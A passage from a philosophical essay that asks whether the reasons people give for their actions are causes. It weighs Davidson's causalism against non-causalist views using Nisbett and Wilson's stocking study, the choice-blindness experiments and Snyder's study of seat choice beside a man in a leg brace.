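Davidson concedes that such mistakes are rare, and that it usually makes no sense to ask people for evidence about their own reasons. But he argues that knowledge of our own reasons can still be causal knowledge, since people can know that one thing caused another without knowing which law covers the case. Although this reply depends on his view of laws, the Charles example can be assessed without it. If you can be wrong about your motive in that example, your sincerity and the fit between your motive and your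 action do not guarantee that you have given the right reason.

Davidson offered no evidence that people make this mistake. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them when the interviewer asked.

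Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by working out a plausible answer, much as a stranger would, rather than by observing what went on in their minds. In several of the studies they reviewed, people who had only heard a description of the situation gave the same explanations as people who had been in it.

Critics disputed what the stocking experiment showed. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the experimenters could detect the effect of position only by comparing many people, whereas each shopper had made a single choice. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position mattered. Someone who examines the stockings from left to right, and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse, will end up with the last pair. She chooses it because of how it compares with the others and because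 it came last, and she would not care if the row ran the other way.

Davidson's readers should also doubt whether the study shows that shoppers gave the wrong reasons for their choices. Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-hand pair because the knit was finer. The knit was no finer, but she may have thought it was, perhaps because of the position of the stockings, and people can act on false beliefs. Her belief about the knit would then be the reason for her choice, and the position would have helped cause that belief. She would be right about the reason she acted on, even though she didn't know why she had the belief. The study shows that shoppers gave the wrong reason only if they formed their opinion of the knit after choosing.

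### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment that rules out this possibility in at least some cases. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials they handed people the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the fifteen trials, they used a conjuror's trick to hand over the photograph of the other woman instead.

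People noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of those trials, and the figure was no higher than 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. One person mentioned liking the woman's earrings, though the woman originally chosen wore none. The researchers called this effect choice blindness. Afterwards they described such an experiment to people who had missed the switches, and 84% thought they would have noticed.

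The effect has held up in other settings. In a study published in 2012, Hall and his colleagues secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues, and 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one of the reversals. But when Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, they guided people through a careful description of how they had chosen before showing them some of the photographs. After these descriptions, people detected 80% of the switches. Petitmengin takes this to show that we can find out how we made a choice, though we seldom make the effort.

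The person who mentioned the earrings was certainly wrong, but we can say why without appealing to causes. The chosen face had no earrings when the choice was made, so nobody could have chosen it in the belief that it had them. Their explanation fails C1, which requires a fitting belief, so we don't need to consider C2, which requires the reason to be a cause. D'Oro, Ginet and Davidson would all reject the explanation, so the experiment does not favour any of them.

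People can be wrong about why they made a choice, even when they explain it sincerely. The psychologist Fiery Cushman describes the process behind such errors in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). He uses "rationalization" in the everyday sense that Davidson avoided, in which a person acts first and then "concocts the beliefs or desires that would have made it rational". He compares all of us to Jason Bourne, the film character who has lost his memory and learns what to think by watching what he does. Cushman thinks this is a sensible way to learn, because habits and instincts often contain information that we have never put into words.

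Cushman adds that people often adopt the attitudes they have concocted. Johansson and his colleagues similarly found in 2014 that when people chose between the same faces again, they were more inclined to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. Suppose a man falsely explains Monday's choice by saying that he likes earrings. On Tuesday he may choose a woman with earrings because he now thinks he likes them, and the same explanation would then be true. It makes good sense of both choices, but it is false of the first because he did not yet have the attitude when he chose. An attitude can therefore make sense of a choice without being the reason for it.

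### Two films and a leg brace

Unlike the people with the photographs, Charles's poisoner had both motives before she acted, and each fits what she did. To find evidence about mistakes like hers, we need an experiment in which people have two reasons for the same choice and would be ashamed of one.

In *Avoidance of the Handicapped* (1979), Melvin Snyder and his colleagues reported an experiment in which participants came to watch a short film and could sit in front of either of two screens. A man with a metal brace on his leg was already sitting at one screen, and a man without a brace at the other. When both screens showed the same film, more than half of the participants sat with the man who wore the brace. When the films were different, only about one in six did. The researchers varied which film went with which man, so the appeal of the films can't explain the difference.

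The researchers suggest that many people wanted to avoid the disabled man but did not want to admit this to themselves. When there was only one film, sitting at the other screen would have made their motive obvious. When there were two, they could tell themselves that they preferred the other film. The study was small, and the researchers inferred these motives from where people sat. But if they were right, someone who said he had chosen his seat for the film could have been sincere. He may have had a mild preference for that film, which fitted his choice but was not why he sat there, or at least not the main reason.

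If so, someone who says "He sat there because he wanted to see that film" is claiming more than that the man wanted to see it and chose a suitable seat. This supports the distinction between acting for a reason and merely having it, which is where Davidson's argument from "because" began. It is also natural to describe the extra claim in causal terms, since the researchers varied only whether the films differed and found that people's choices changed with it. An agronomist finds out in the same way whether a fertilizer makes wheat grow taller.

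### How non-causalists can read the experiments

A non-causalist can accept all these results but deny that they are about reasons in the philosopher's sense. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein says that giving a reason for something one did means showing a way that leads to it. This can be the way one actually went, or a way one could have gone, offered to justify the action. Nisbett and Wilson treated a shopper's praise of the knit as a report on what had influenced her and marked it wrong, but she may have been giving the second kind of reason by telling them what was good about the stockings.

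That is a fair point about the shop, where the interviewers asked people to explain a quality judgement they had just made, but it works less well for the films. A friend who asks the man why he didn't sit with the man in the brace wants to know which reason he acted on. The friend will not be satisfied with another reason that would have led to the same seat.

Eric Schwitzgebel meets a similar problem with beliefs in *A theory of rationalization* (2015). He also uses "rationalization" in the everyday sense, for defending a belief on grounds that are not what drives it. His definition requires the causes of the belief to be very different from the grounds the person offers. He admits that this condition is slippery, because the causes of most beliefs are so complicated that "the causes" may refer to the believer's whole history, or only to one or two items that happen to catch our attention.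 He considers replacing the phrase with "the real reason" for the belief. A non-causalist might welcome the change, but it would not explain how a real reason differs from a pretended one.

Ginet can explain the difference in the film case by saying that the man sat where he did intending to avoid his neighbour, but has hidden this intention from himself. The man is therefore wrong about his reason, and the account doesn't require the intention to have caused his choice. But it does require intentions that people can sincerely deny having. Since the man won't confirm the intention, we ascribe it to him because people like him choose differently when they have no excuse. Ginet may reply that this is only how we find out about the intention. That reply is consistent, but he then relies on a pattern that a causalist would expect and that his own account does not predict.

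Kietzmann has more trouble, because he takes the reason for an action to be the one that figures in the agent's practical knowledge of what she is doing. The man at the screen doesn't seem to know that he is avoiding anyone. Kietzmann could say that the man knows but won't admit it, which may well be true of some people who deceive themselves. Otherwise he has to say that the brace influenced the man's choice without giving him his reason for it, as nervousness might have.

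D'Oro could take a similar line. The wish to see a film and the wish to avoid an awkward encounter both make sense of where the man sat. If nothing else about him favours one over the other, she accepts that there may be no answer as to which was his reason. Yet about a third or more of the participants seem to have changed seats because the second film gave them an excuse, and it would be strange if this were true of the group but there were no fact about which members it was true of. D'Oro can answer that this is a fact about what influenced them, not about their reasons. But then the man who insists that he sat there for the film may not be mistaken, even if he would have sat there whatever was showing, whereas most people would say that he was fooling himself.
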